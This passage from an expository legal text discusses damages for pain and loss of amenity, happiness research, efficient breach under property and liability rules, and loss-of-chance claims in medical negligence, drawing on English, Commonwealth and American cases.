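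Lawyers call this non-pecuniary loss. English courts usually award one sum for it, but the Law Commission's *Damages for Personal Injury* (1995) lists pain and suffering separately from loss of amenity. Pain and suffering is what the injured person feels, including distress about the injury. Loss of amenity is what they can no longer do. American lawyers often speak of loss of enjoyment of life, which covers much the same ground as loss of amenity but puts more weight on pleasure. (Forsyth's £2,500 for his shallow swimming pool was a contract version of loss of amenity.)

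A runner who loses a leg normally suffers both kinds of loss, so the distinction between them makes little difference. It matters a great deal when the injury leaves the claimant unable to feel anything.

### Claimants who cannot feel the loss

In *Wise v Kaye* (1962), an accident had left a 20-year-old woman permanently unconscious. She claimed nothing for pain, but the English Court of Appeal upheld £15,000 for the rest of her non-pecuniary loss. The House of Lords heard a similar case in *West (H.) & Son Ltd v Shephard* (1963), reported in 1964. Phyllis Shephard, aged 41, had severe brain damage, could not move her arms or legs and had about five years to live. She may have been dimly aware of her condition. The judges upheld her £17,500 award by three to two. Lord Morris reasoned that an unconscious person does not suffer but has still lost the ordinary life they would have had.

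Lord Reid dissented. He thought an injured person's loss consists of both what they have lost and how they feel about it, and that the feeling usually matters more to them. An unconscious claimant should therefore get something, but less than a conscious one. He also accepted that a brave person who takes up new interests should not get less for being brave. These views are hard to combine, because if feelings matter more, cheerfulness should reduce an award just as unconsciousness does.

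The High Court of Australia departed from *West* by four to one in *Skelton v Collins* (1966) and allowed only a moderate sum for a permanently unconscious man. The Singapore Court of Appeal followed the English rule in *Tan Kok Lam (next friend to Teng Eng) v Hong Choon Peng* (2001). A motorcycle had knocked down a 67-year-old woman and left her in a persistent vegetative state. The trial judge had cut her award for loss of amenity from S$80,000 to S$21,000, and the Court of Appeal restored the larger sum.

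New York's highest court took the narrowest view in *McDougald v Garber* (1989). Emma McDougald, aged 31, lost oxygen during a caesarean operation and never came out of a coma. The parties disputed whether she had any awareness. The jury awarded $1 million for conscious pain and suffering and $3.5 million for the lost pleasures of life. The trial judge replaced both awards with a single award of $2 million. Chief Judge Wachtler ordered a new trial on these damages. He held that a claimant needs "some level of awareness" to recover for lost enjoyment, and that juries should not award a separate sum for it.

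Wachtler's main reason for requiring the victim to be aware of the loss was that money is useless to someone who can neither spend it nor enjoy giving it away. He accepted that a more careless surgeon who caused worse brain damage might then pay less, but thought that raising the award to prevent this would punish the surgeon rather than compensate the victim. Titone, dissenting in *McDougald v. Garber*, regarded lost enjoyment as an objective loss that does not depend on the victim's awareness of it.

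The argument about usefulness would also rule out damages for lost earnings. McDougald had an unchallenged award of $770,978 for lost earnings, on top of the cost of her care, and she could not enjoy that money either. Courts award lost earnings because the claimant would have had them without the wrong. Under the same test, an unconscious person would have lost more enjoyment than a conscious one.

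Suppose a woman would have rated her life at 8 out of 10 if she had not had an accident. If the accident paralyses her and she now rates her life at 6, she has lost 2 points. If it leaves her unconscious, she has none of the good experiences that made up the 8. Justice Menzies, dissenting in *Skelton*, thought such a person had "lost everything". A court that awards her little or nothing is counting distress about the loss but leaving out the happiness she would otherwise have had.

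### An ability, an experience or a comfort

In 1972, the British legal scholar Anthony Ogus set out three ways to justify these awards, which Veitch summarises in *The Implications of Lindal*. A court can put a value on the lost ability, whatever use the claimant made of it. It can base the award on the claimant's own distress. Or, instead of valuing the loss, it can award money for things that would comfort the claimant, such as a holiday or a specially adapted hobby.

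| What the award is for | Permanently unconscious claimant | Claimant who is happy despite the injury | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lost ability | Full award for loss of amenity | No reduction | *West* |
| Felt experience | Little or nothing | Less | *McDougald*; partly *Skelton* |
| Comfort that money can buy | Nothing | Depends on what would still help | *Andrews* |

The last row comes from three Canadian Supreme Court decisions of 19 January 1978, known as the trilogy. In the best known, *Andrews v Grand & Toy Alberta*, Justice Dickson chose the comfort theory and capped damages for this kind of loss at C$100,000, except in exceptional cases. He noted that the loss cannot be measured objectively and, as Best Lawyers reports, he worried about the size of American awards. He also thought that badly injured people would need less extra money for comfort if their damages already paid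 for proper care.

The Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Lindal v Lindal* (1981). A car crash had left a 19-year-old with little control over his limbs, impaired speech, depression and paranoia. The trial judge thought his mental injuries made his case exceptional and awarded C$135,000. The Supreme Court reduced the award to C$100,000 and repeated that the gravity of an injury does not by itself determine the award. Courts adjust the limit for inflation, and Law Times' *The current state of pain and suffering compensation* puts it at around C$470,000 in early 2026.

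Under the comfort theory, unconscious claimants need no award for comforts because they feel no distress. The theory explains the C$100,000 cap much less well. Nobody had shown that useful comforts could not cost more than that, and a claimant with a milder injury might benefit from more of them than a claimant who can do very little. Veitch found that Canadian judges still compared one injury with another, as a court would if it were valuing lost abilities.

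### Brackets and tariffs in England

English judges also compare injuries, using guidelines from the Judicial College, which trains judges. The guidelines give a range of awards for each kind of injury. The 17th edition (2024) suggests roughly £396,000 to £493,000 for paralysis of all four limbs and £67,000 to £80,000 for the loss of an eye. These ranges come from earlier awards, so they help judges treat similar claimants alike, but they don't show that the general level of awards is right. The Law Commission recommended in 1999 that courts multiply awards for serious injuries by between 1.5 and 2. In *Heil v Rankin* (2000), the Court of Appeal raised the highest awards by only about a third and left those below £10,000 unchanged.

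Parliament went further for whiplash, the neck and back injury common in car crashes. For accidents from 31 May 2021, a tariff fixes the sum according to how long the injury lasts, up to two years. The lowest sum was originally £240, for injuries lasting up to three months, and the government raised the figures by about 15 per cent in 2025. Tariff sums are generally lower than the guideline ones (New Law Journal, *Claimants win out in hybrid whiplash compensation test case*, 2024).

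This left courts with two price lists for people who hurt something else in the same crash. Kennedys' *Clarity on mixed injuries from the Supreme Court* (2024) reports that almost half of the claims on the official online portal included an injury outside the tariff. In *Hassam v Rabot* (2024), Mr Rabot had whiplash and injured knees. The UK Supreme Court approved a method that works like this on his figures:

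1. Find the tariff sum for the whiplash: £1,390.
2. Value the knees by the ordinary guidelines: £2,500.
3. Add them: £3,890.
4. Deduct something for suffering that both injuries caused, taking it from the ordinary sum and not from the tariff. The trial judge deducted £790, leaving £3,100.
5. Check that the total is at least what the knees alone would have earned him, £2,500.

The deduction keeps a claimant from being paid twice for one loss. If Rabot's neck and his knees would each have kept him from playing football for a month, he still missed only one month of football. The insurers' side argued that the tariff already paid for everything the two injuries caused together, according to Farrar's Building's *Supreme Court in Hassam v Rabot [2024] confirms approach to PSLA calculations*. On that view, he could recover further damages only for what the knees alone had caused. But the Act limits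 the tariff to whiplash, and the insurers' reading would have let an injury with lower damages reduce the damages for one with higher damages. The minimum in step 5 prevents that reduction.

### American juries and expert valuations

American juries usually get no brackets to guide their awards. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996), Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein tested how open to suggestion this leaves them. They gave students a short account of a woman who said her birth-control pills had caused her ovarian cancer, and varied how much money she asked for.

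| Sum requested | Average award (approximate) |
|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $36,000 |
| $5 million | $440,000 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 |

The average award varied nearly five-hundredfold between versions, although the injury was the same in each. The students decided alone after reading very little, so a real jury would probably be less erratic. But deliberation probably wouldn't help much if every juror had heard the same number.

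The Supreme Court of Texas considered a similar issue in *Gregory v Chohan* (2023), a case about a man killed in a motorway pile-up. The family's lawyer had mentioned the prices of a fighter jet and a Rothko painting. The court reversed an award of around $15 million for the family's grief and lost companionship. *Texas Supreme Court Reverses $15M Jury Award* (Johnson, 2023) describes the leading opinion as rejecting arbitrary figures. Justice Blacklock, who wrote that opinion, wanted a rational link between the evidence and the amount, but a majority did not support every point he made.

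One way to supply such a link is to call an economist. In *Sherrod v Berry* (1985), a police officer had shot and killed a man, and Stanley Smith testified about what he called the hedonic value of life, its value beyond the money a person earns. The jury awarded $850,000 for this and $300,000 for lost earnings. An appeal court at first praised his evidence, but the judgment was later reversed on other grounds, as the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Hedonic Damages Legal Decisions from 1985* (2022) records.

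The method starts from the money people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $230 a year for a job that will kill one of them, together they value one life at $2.3 million, the figure Reed Smith (1998) attributes to Smith. The economist then subtracts earnings and, if the victim survived, estimates the percentage of life's enjoyment the injury took away.

Many courts have since refused to hear this evidence. In *Hein v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1994), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee pointed out that a forecast of lost enjoyment, unlike one of lost earnings, can never be checked, even years later. The deeper problem is that the price a worker accepts for a small risk of death doesn't measure what life is worth to that worker. Someone who takes $230 for a 1 in 10,000 risk would not accept $2.3 million to be killed. And however carefully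 the economist calculates the value of a whole life, the percentage of it that a surviving victim has lost is still a guess.

### How far people adapt

Evidence about how happy injured people actually are could at least replace the guess about percentages. Lord Pearce, in the majority in *West*, supposed that a disabled man talking with friends by the fire might be as happy as he would have been playing golf. Psychologists have tried to find out whether injured people are as happy as they would have been without the injury.

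In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 people in neither group. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the paralysed group at 2.96 and the comparison group at 3.82. The gap of 0.86 between the paralysed and comparison groups is substantial on this scale, although later writers often cite the study as proof that paralysis barely affects happiness. The researchers had no ratings from before the accidents, so they could not measure how far anyone had recovered.

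In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used a British survey that asked the same people every year how satisfied they were with their lives. They estimated that people who became severely disabled later regained about 30 per cent of the satisfaction they had lost, and people who became moderately disabled regained about 50 per cent. If a severe disability first lowered someone's satisfaction by one point, their satisfaction would still be about 0.7 of a point lower after they adapted.

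Richard Lucas (2007) found even less recovery. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people from the same British survey for a shorter time. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and then changed little. The 30 and 50 per cent figures seem rough, because the two analyses share a data source and still disagree, and Oswald and Powdthavee themselves called their calculations illustrative. In line with Lucas's results, Paul McNamee and Silvia Mendolia (2014) later found a large negative association between chronic pain and life satisfaction in about 90,000 responses to an Australian survey.

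### Whether juries pay too much

The American law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Illusory Losses* (2008) that juries overestimate how much happiness many injuries take away. A trial makes jurors concentrate on an injury such as a lost leg, whereas the injured person spends most of the day thinking about other things. But people adapt poorly to chronic pain and mental illness, so he thought juries might award too little for those. He also accepted that someone can lose a valuable capability without becoming less happy, and that damages might cover that loss.

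If the award is for a lost ability, as in *West*, a jury that gives a cheerful amputee a large sum has made no mistake about happiness, because it was not valuing happiness. The charge of overpayment therefore applies only to courts that compensate felt experience. Even there, it requires some idea of the right sum for a given fall in happiness, which the studies do not provide.

Rick Swedloff and Peter Huang objected in *Tort Damages and the New Science of Happiness* (2010) that happiness research does not show that juries overcompensate and does not yet justify changing the rules. Most of it measures how people rate their lives or predict their feelings, which differs from deciding a case after hearing evidence about one person. A rating can also hide a loss, since a man who has stopped expecting to walk may rate his life a 7 and still be willing to pay almost anything to walk again.

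In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (2007), Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger argued that courts should stop awarding damages for the enjoyment of life that a disability supposedly removes. They relied on disabled people's own reports that their lives are good, and said that such awards endorse the belief that disability is a tragedy. They would still compensate for physical pain, medical costs, and the practical expense of living in a society that provides poorly for disabled people.

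Their proposal would remove a bad incentive, since a claimant now gets more money by persuading a jury that their life is ruined. It is less certain that damages awards do much to shape public attitudes, because most people never hear about them. The proposal would also leave some losses uncompensated. A pianist who loses a hand may come to enjoy life as much as before, but a ramp or an adapted car will not let her play the pieces she used to play.

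## Property rules, liability rules and efficient breach since 1970

A pianist who loses a hand in a car accident receives the sum a court fixes, although she would never have sold the hand for it. Courts treat most broken promises similarly. A seller who fails to deliver pays what the court, not the buyer, thinks delivery was worth.

Expectation damages can be read as second-best redress for a wrong, which courts give because forcing the seller to deliver would come too late or be too troublesome. They can also be read as a price, so that a seller who pays them has done everything the law requires. The sum is the same either way, but the choice of reading affects whether a court should order the seller to deliver, and whether a seller who breaks a contract for profit should keep that profit.

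### Holmes and the bad man

The best-known statement of the price reading comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about what courts will do to him. To the bad man, a duty to keep a contract means that he must pay damages if he breaks it, "and nothing else". Holmes compared a company that takes land under a statutory power with a person who wrongfully takes goods and can't return them. Both must pay the fair value, so the bad man sees no difference.

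Holmes found support in a seventeenth-century case, *Bromage v Genning*, in which Lord Coke thought that a man who promised to grant a lease meant to keep a choice between granting it and paying damages. Holmes admitted that this went further than the law of his own day. Some courts could order specific performance, which requires defendants to do what they promised, and could imprison those who refused. Holmes thought these cases were too few to base a theory on.

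English and American courts still normally order specific performance only if damages would be inadequate, as when someone has agreed to sell land or a unique object. In *Co-operative Insurance Society v Argyll Stores* (1997), a company had promised its landlord that it would keep a supermarket in Sheffield open until 2014, but closed it in 1995 because it was losing money. The House of Lords refused to make the company reopen it. Lord Hoffmann was concerned that a landlord with such an order could demand far more than its own loss to release the company.

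### One boat and two buyers

Holmes described what courts would do, without claiming that breaking contracts was good. In 1970 Robert Birmingham went further and argued that the law should encourage a breach if the party who breaks the contract still profits after putting the other party in as good a position as performance would have. Lawyers call this an efficient breach, and Richard Posner made the idea famous in his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*. In Posner's example, a manufacturer breaks its contract with one customer, who loses $1,000, to supply another who urgently needs the same parts and will pay $1,250 extra. The manufacturer can compensate the first customer in full and keep $250.

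Suppose a seller agrees to sell a boat for 100 to a buyer who values it at 120. Before delivery or payment, someone else offers 150, the most they would pay.

| What happens | Seller ends up with | First buyer gains | Who has the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller delivers and nobody resells | 100 | 20 | First buyer |
| The seller breaks the contract and pays damages of 20 | 130 | 20 | Second buyer |
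| A court orders delivery and the first buyer resells | 100 | 50 | Second buyer |
| The first buyer has a right to delivery and gives it up for 35 | 115 | 35 | Second buyer |
| The seller breaks the contract and hands over the extra 50 | 100 | 50 | Second buyer |

Moving the boat to the person who values it most creates an extra 30. If the remedy is damages, the seller gets all of it. Specific performance lets the first buyer bargain for some or all of it. The first buyer will want at least 20 to release the seller, and the seller will pay at most 50. The last row shows a gain-based award, which English courts make for breach of contract only in exceptional cases, following *Attorney General v Blake* (2000).

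If everyone can bargain easily, the boat reaches the second buyer under any of these remedies. The remedy matters more if the first buyer is abroad and the second needs an answer today. A seller who expects to pay damages will accept the offer of 150, but one who would have to hand over the extra 50 gains nothing by accepting and may deliver to the first buyer instead.

Damages of 20 also discourage wasteful breaches. If the second offer were only 110, the seller would have 90 left after paying damages, less than the 100 from delivering the boat as agreed. If damages were only 5, the seller would have 105 left and would accept the second offer, so the boat would go to the person who valued it less.

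Some sellers break a contract to avoid a loss. Suppose the seller has to build the boat, and an accident at the yard raises the cost to 200, which is 100 more than the price. Delivery would gain the buyer only 20. If the remedy is damages, the seller pays 20 and nobody builds the boat. A buyer with a right to specific performance could instead demand up to 100 to release the seller, which is the problem that worried Lord Hoffmann.

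### Three ways to protect a right

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave a more general account of when a court should let people take something and pay for it. The law first decides who is entitled to something, such as a house, clean air or silence. It then has to choose how to protect that entitlement:

1. Property rule. Anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts.
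2. Liability rule. Someone can take or destroy the entitlement without consent if they pay a value that a court or other public body sets.
3. Inalienability. The holder cannot sell the entitlement, even to a willing buyer.

The same thing can have all three kinds of protection. A property rule protects a house from a private buyer, a liability rule applies when the government takes the house to build a road, and the law may refuse to enforce a sale the owner made while drunk. In the boat example, specific performance is a property rule and damages are a liability rule.

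An advantage of property rules is that nobody has to guess what something is worth to its owner. Calabresi and Melamed explain their weakness with a tract of land divided among 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 people in a nearby town would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the townspeople as a park, so everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, and if enough of them do, the sale fails. Townspeople may also pretend not to want the park, hoping their neighbours will pay for it. A compulsory purchase at a fixed price, with a tax on the town, avoids both problems.

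A court may set the wrong price, however. An owner who asks for $12,000 when the neighbours accepted $10,000 may be bluffing or may love the place, and a court can't easily tell which. The case for a liability rule is therefore strongest when bargaining is very difficult, as with accidents, since drivers can't negotiate with every pedestrian they might hit.

Inalienability may be sensible when a sale would hurt outsiders who can't practically pay to prevent it. Some of that harm has no acceptable price, such as the distress people feel at seeing others sold into slavery. A legislature may also ban certain sales because it thinks people will regret them. Even where selling kidneys is banned, a court can still award damages to someone who loses a kidney in a car crash.

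The scheme also helps to explain why the law doesn't just charge thieves the market value of what they steal. Suppose an armchair would fetch £50, but its owner inherited it and wouldn't sell for less than £500. A thief who values it at £80 would be willing to pay £50, and the chair would end up with someone who values it much less than its owner does. The thief could have offered to buy the chair instead. Calabresi and Melamed conclude that the law punishes theft partly to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

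### A cement plant and an auction site

Courts had usually had three choices in pollution cases. Calabresi and Melamed's scheme has four, because either the polluter or the person harmed may hold the entitlement, and either a property rule or a liability rule may protect it.

| | Neighbours are entitled to clean air | Factory is entitled to pollute |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | The factory must stop unless the neighbours agree | The neighbours must pay whatever the factory asks if they want it to stop |
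| Liability rule | The factory may pollute if it pays damages | The neighbours may stop the factory if they compensate it |

The fourth option, in the bottom right, could suit a factory that employs poor workers and pollutes a rich suburb. The homeowners could have clean air, but they, rather than the workers, would bear the cost. The Supreme Court of Arizona reached a similar solution in *Spur Industries v Del E. Webb* (1972), after a developer built a retirement town near a cattle feedlot. The court ordered the feedlot to move or shut down and the developer to compensate its owner.

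New York's highest court moved from a property rule to a liability rule in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, in a decision by Judge Bergan (1970). Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were damaging neighbouring land. Under the existing rule, courts stopped any nuisance that did substantial damage, whatever the cost to the defendant. The trial court had valued the permanent damage to the neighbours at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant, which employed over 300 people.

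All five judges who took part wanted to avoid closing the plant immediately. The majority granted an injunction that would end once the company paid for the permanent damage. They rejected giving the company 18 months to find a cleaner method, because progress depended on the whole cement industry and the threat of closure would pressure the company to settle. Under an injunction without the payment condition, the neighbours could have demanded anything from $185,000 to the company's cost of closing the plant.

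Judge Jasen, dissenting, objected that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" and that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. Bergan thought that the risk of paying permanent damages would encourage plant owners to do research. That may be true of owners who have yet to be sued, but Jasen seems right about this company, because one payment covered all future harm to these neighbours however much dust the plant produced. Annual damages would have given the company a continuing reason to reduce the dust, but would have led to repeated lawsuits. The award also left out harm to other people's health, which the majority thought was a matter for public agencies.

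Patents raise the same issue, since they give their owner a right to exclude others. In *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), a jury found that eBay had infringed a patent on a method of selling goods online. The appeal court applied a general rule that a patent owner who wins gets an injunction except in unusual circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. A patent owner must show that:

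1. it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired;
2. money would not be adequate compensation;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The judges also rejected the trial court's suggestion that an owner who only licenses its patents can never meet this test. In a separate opinion, Justice Kennedy warned that some firms use the threat of an injunction to demand excessive fees. Suppose a phone maker would have paid £50,000 for a licence to a minor feature while designing a phone, but removing the feature after launch would cost £5 million. An injunction could then be worth nearly £5 million to the patent's owner. In another opinion, Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that courts had traditionally granted injunctions in most patent cases, because it is hard to protect a right to exclude people by letting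 them use the invention for a fee.

MercExchange failed to get an injunction when the case went back to the trial court, and eBay bought the patents in a settlement in 2008. Christopher Seaman found in a 2016 study that American trial courts had since mostly refused injunctions to patent owners who did not compete with the infringer. A competitor may lose customers in ways that are hard to measure in money, whereas a firm that only sells licences has already shown that it will accept money.

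### The right to performance

The seller of the boat can telephone the first buyer and make an offer. On Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning, the seller looks more like the thief, who could have made an offer, than the driver, who could not. This is a problem for anyone who uses bargaining costs to defend a rule that lets the seller break the contract first and pay afterwards.

In *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989), Daniel Friedmann argued that a remedy for breach of contract does not turn the buyer's right to performance into an option to pay. He asked why, if a seller may break a contract whenever someone offers more, people may not take their neighbours' property on the same terms. If the first buyer already owns the boat and has left it with the seller for repairs, and the seller sells it for 150, the owner can claim the 150 and not just the boat's value to them.

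He also doubted that breach saves money. If the seller delivers and the first buyer resells, there are two sales. A breach replaces one of them with a claim for damages, which will usually cost more than a sale, and the first buyer may also sue the second buyer for persuading the seller to break the contract. Defenders of efficient breach can answer that the seller may be a dealer who finds new buyers more easily than the first buyer could. This is convincing for some sales, but it doesn't explain why the dealer should keep the whole profit.

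The argument for efficient breach also requires damages to leave the first buyer no worse off. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010) point out in *Breach Is For Suckers* that damages often fail to do this. The rules on mitigation, certainty and remoteness exclude some losses. Litigation is slow and expensive, and courts rarely compensate for distress, except in cases such as a ruined wedding or funeral.

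Suppose the second offer for the boat is 125, and claiming damages costs the first buyer 8 that they cannot recover. The seller breaks the contract, pays 20 in damages and ends up with 105, a gain of 5. The first buyer gets 20 but has spent 8, so together they are 3 worse off than if the seller had delivered. The seller goes ahead because the first buyer bears the 8. An English court would normally make the seller pay much of it, but in the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers.

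### Morality and what the parties agreed

Seana Shiffrin's objection in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007) would apply even if damages were complete. Morally, a person must keep a promise unless the other person releases them, and offering money instead is not enough. Contract law uses the language of promises but normally requires only payment. Shiffrin argued that the law should not make it harder for people to be moral, and that judges who justify damages by praising efficient breach invite people to take their promises less seriously. She did not argue that courts should enforce morality for its own sake.

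One answer is that the law does not force anyone to act badly, because the seller remains free to deliver or to ask for a release. Steven Shavell offered another in *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?* (2005). Contracts rarely cover every situation. If the parties to the boat contract had considered a cost of 200, they would probably have agreed that the seller need not build the boat. Breaking the literal promise is then arguably not immoral, because it follows what they would have agreed. This argument fits the accident at the yard well but the better offer less well, since a buyer who had thought of such an offer might have asked for a share.

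In *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011), Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz argued that commercial parties usually agree, in effect, that the seller will either deliver or pay the buyer's expected gain. A seller who takes a better offer and pays the buyer has therefore kept the contract. The buyer accepts this because it lowers the price. Suppose delivery is worth 120 to the buyer and there is a one in ten chance that someone else will offer the seller 150. A right to the extra 30 is worth 3 to the buyer on average and costs the seller 3, so a seller who has to grant it will charge about 103 instead of 100. The buyer gains nothing on average, and both sides would have to bear the cost of enforcing the right.

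The calculation gives two companies a good reason to agree to such terms, but it does not show that they did. Most contracts simply require the seller to deliver. If paying counted as performance, it would also be hard to explain why a court can ever order delivery, or why someone who persuades a seller not to deliver can be liable in tort. Markovits and Schwartz confined their argument to sophisticated parties, so it does not cover a homeowner who hires a builder and does not know about expectation damages.

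### How people judge a deliberate breach

In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (2009), Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and Jonathan Baron reported three studies in which people read about broken contracts in online questionnaires.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| A contractor broke the contract to earn more, or to avoid losing money | People were more punitive when the contractor wanted to earn more |
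| The parties negotiated damages before the breach, or afterwards | People were less punitive when the negotiation came first |
| The same loss came from a deliberate breach, or from someone's negligence | People were more punitive towards the person who broke the contract |

Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes one case in which a contractor fails to refinish a floor because he has taken a better-paid job. In the other version, a neighbour causes a gas leak that keeps the contractor out of the house. People awarded higher damages against the contractor than against the neighbour, although they were told the harm was the same. Under the expectation measure, the contractor's motive would not affect the damages.

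Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman suggested that a breach makes its victim feel like a sucker. In three further experiments, they found that when a breach looked like exploitation, people became angry and inclined to retaliate, even if retaliating would leave them worse off. These studies used imagined cases, so they are better evidence of what people think of a breach than of what they would do about one.

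Later evidence is mixed. In *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation*, most participants did not call a breach immoral if the other side received full compensation, whatever the motive. This may be compatible with the earlier findings, since someone can think that a greedy contractor should pay more without thinking that a fully compensated breach is immoral. Because real awards often fall short of full compensation, people may also object to an actual breach that they would accept if the compensation were complete.

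Wilkinson-Ryan also tested contracts that state the damages in advance. According to Omnia, people would break such a contract for a smaller profit than an otherwise identical one for which a court would award the same sum. In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010), she explained that such a clause makes clear what each side expects. The finding gives Markovits and Schwartz some support, since people seem to accept a promise to deliver or pay when the contract contains one. But it suggests that people don't read that promise into a contract that doesn't specify damages.

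Damages are the usual remedy for breach of contract, but Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell (2023) found that people generally expect courts to order performance. One of their surveys asked about a contractor who had agreed to build a deck, a case in which a court would normally award money. Experience may change such beliefs. Hoffman's *From Promise to Form* (2016) found, in a large national sample, that younger people who had made more contracts online were more likely to think that contract law is unforgiving of breach.

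The law may also affect people's moral views. *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions* reports an experiment that compared decisions with and without specific performance as the default remedy. The remedy strongly affected how people judged a breach and how willing they were to bargain. Public opinion is therefore a weak argument for either remedy, since changing the law might change the opinion. The effect on bargaining also matters in the boat example, because the first buyer may refuse an offer of 35 that would leave both sides better off.

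## Lost chances since 1981

A buyer whose boat never arrives can easily show that the boat would have come without the breach, but a patient whose doctor misses a cancer often can't show what earlier treatment would have achieved. Suppose prompt treatment cures 40 in every 100 patients with a disease, and treatment a year later cures none. A doctor negligently causes a year's delay, and the patient dies. The family recovers nothing, because on the balance of probabilities the patient would have died anyway. If prompt treatment cured 60 in 100, the family would recover in full.

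If full damages are £100,000, a court that valued the chance instead would award the two families £40,000 and £60,000. Lawyers call this a claim for loss of a chance.

### A beauty contest and a law review article

English judges had valued a chance long before King and others applied the idea to patients. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), Seymour Hicks ran a beauty contest with 12 three-year acting engagements as prizes. Miss Chaplin was one of 50 finalists, so she would probably not have won. Hicks broke his contract with her by failing to give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final interview, but he argued that she should get only nominal damages because nobody could assess such an uncertain loss. The Court of Appeal upheld the jury's award of £100 because the chance he had promised her was worth money.

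American courts adopted the medical version later. *Genomic medicine and the “loss of chance” medical malpractice doctrine* (Wagner and Meyer, 2021) traces it to a 1966 judgment about a missed bowel obstruction. Joseph King gave it a theory in *Causation, Valuation, and Chance in Personal Injury Torts Involving Preexisting Conditions and Future Consequences* (1981). He thought courts had confused whether the defendant caused a loss with what the lost thing was worth. He argued that a patient should still have to prove that negligence probably reduced their chance of recovery, but that the court should then value the lost chance according to its probability. This would raise some awards and lower others, because King thought a court overcompensates a patient when it treats a 95 per cent chance as a certainty.

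Two years later, in *Herskovits v Group Health Cooperative* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington let a jury hear a claim over a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer that had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. The judges who allowed the claim gave two different explanations. Justice Dore relaxed the test of causation, so a clinic could have to pay for a death it probably did not cause. He thought the usual test gave doctors a "blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance was below 50 per cent. He limited damages to losses that the early death directly caused, such as lost earnings. Justice Pearson followed King and treated the lost chance as the injury, so the clinic would pay for a smaller loss that it probably did cause.

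### The Massachusetts formula

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave the fullest defence of Pearson's approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* in 2008. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained of stomach trouble from 1995. His doctor, Neil Birnbaum, knew that Matsuyama had a raised risk of stomach cancer, but waited until May 1999 to order the tests that would have found it. Matsuyama died that October. The jury found that the cancer had been at stage 2 when Birnbaum was first negligent, which gave Matsuyama a 37.5 per cent chance of survival. The jury put full damages for the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5 per cent of that, $328,125, as well as $160,000 for pain and suffering.

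The court upheld the award and told juries in future to calculate as follows:

1. Assess full damages for the death or injury.
2. Find the patient's chance of survival or cure just before the negligence.
3. Find the chance that remained after it.
4. Subtract the second chance from the first.
5. Multiply the full damages by the difference.

In the court's example, full damages are $600,000 and the patient's chance falls from 45 to 15 per cent, so the award is $600,000 × 30% = $180,000. The trial judge in Matsuyama had left out steps 3 and 4 and so assumed that no chance remained. On the evidence, the remaining chance was between 0 and 5 per cent. At 5 per cent the award would have been $875,000 × 32.5% = $284,375, but the defendants had not made that specific objection at trial.

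Chief Justice Marshall denied that this weakened the standard of proof, because the family still had to prove that negligence had probably reduced the chance. She also rejected the complaint that medical statistics are speculative. An estimate of 49 per cent is no more speculative than one of 51 per cent if the evidence is equally good. But she limited the rule to medical negligence, partly because good statistics are more often available in that field and partly because patients rely on doctors to maximise their chances.

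*Loss of Chance, Probabilistic Cause, and Damage Calculations* (2013) argues that the formula is wrong, and that courts in Indiana, Nevada, New Mexico, Ohio and Oklahoma have made the same mistake. Counting patients shows one way it can go wrong. Suppose 100 patients have the chances in the court's example. With proper care 45 would live, but after the negligence only 15 do. The negligence therefore causes 30 of the 85 deaths, and the harm is 30 × $600,000 = $18 million. If each of the 85 families receives $180,000, they get $15.3 million in total. The other $2.7 million is for the chances that the 15 survivors also lost, but the survivors are unlikely to sue. If only the families of the dead can claim, the accurate share is 30/85, about 35 per cent, and each family should get about $212,000.

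### Hotson, Gregg and Tabet

The House of Lords first rejected a claim of this kind in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A boy fractured his hip when he fell out of a tree, and the hospital took five days to find the injury. The joint was permanently damaged. The trial judge found a 75 per cent likelihood that the fall had already cut off too much of the blood supply, which left a 25 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. He awarded a quarter of full damages, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

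The House of Lords unanimously reversed the award. By the time the boy reached the hospital, either enough blood vessels had survived the fall or they had not. Courts decide such questions about the past on the balance of probabilities. Enough vessels had probably not survived, so the boy had no chance left for the hospital to destroy.

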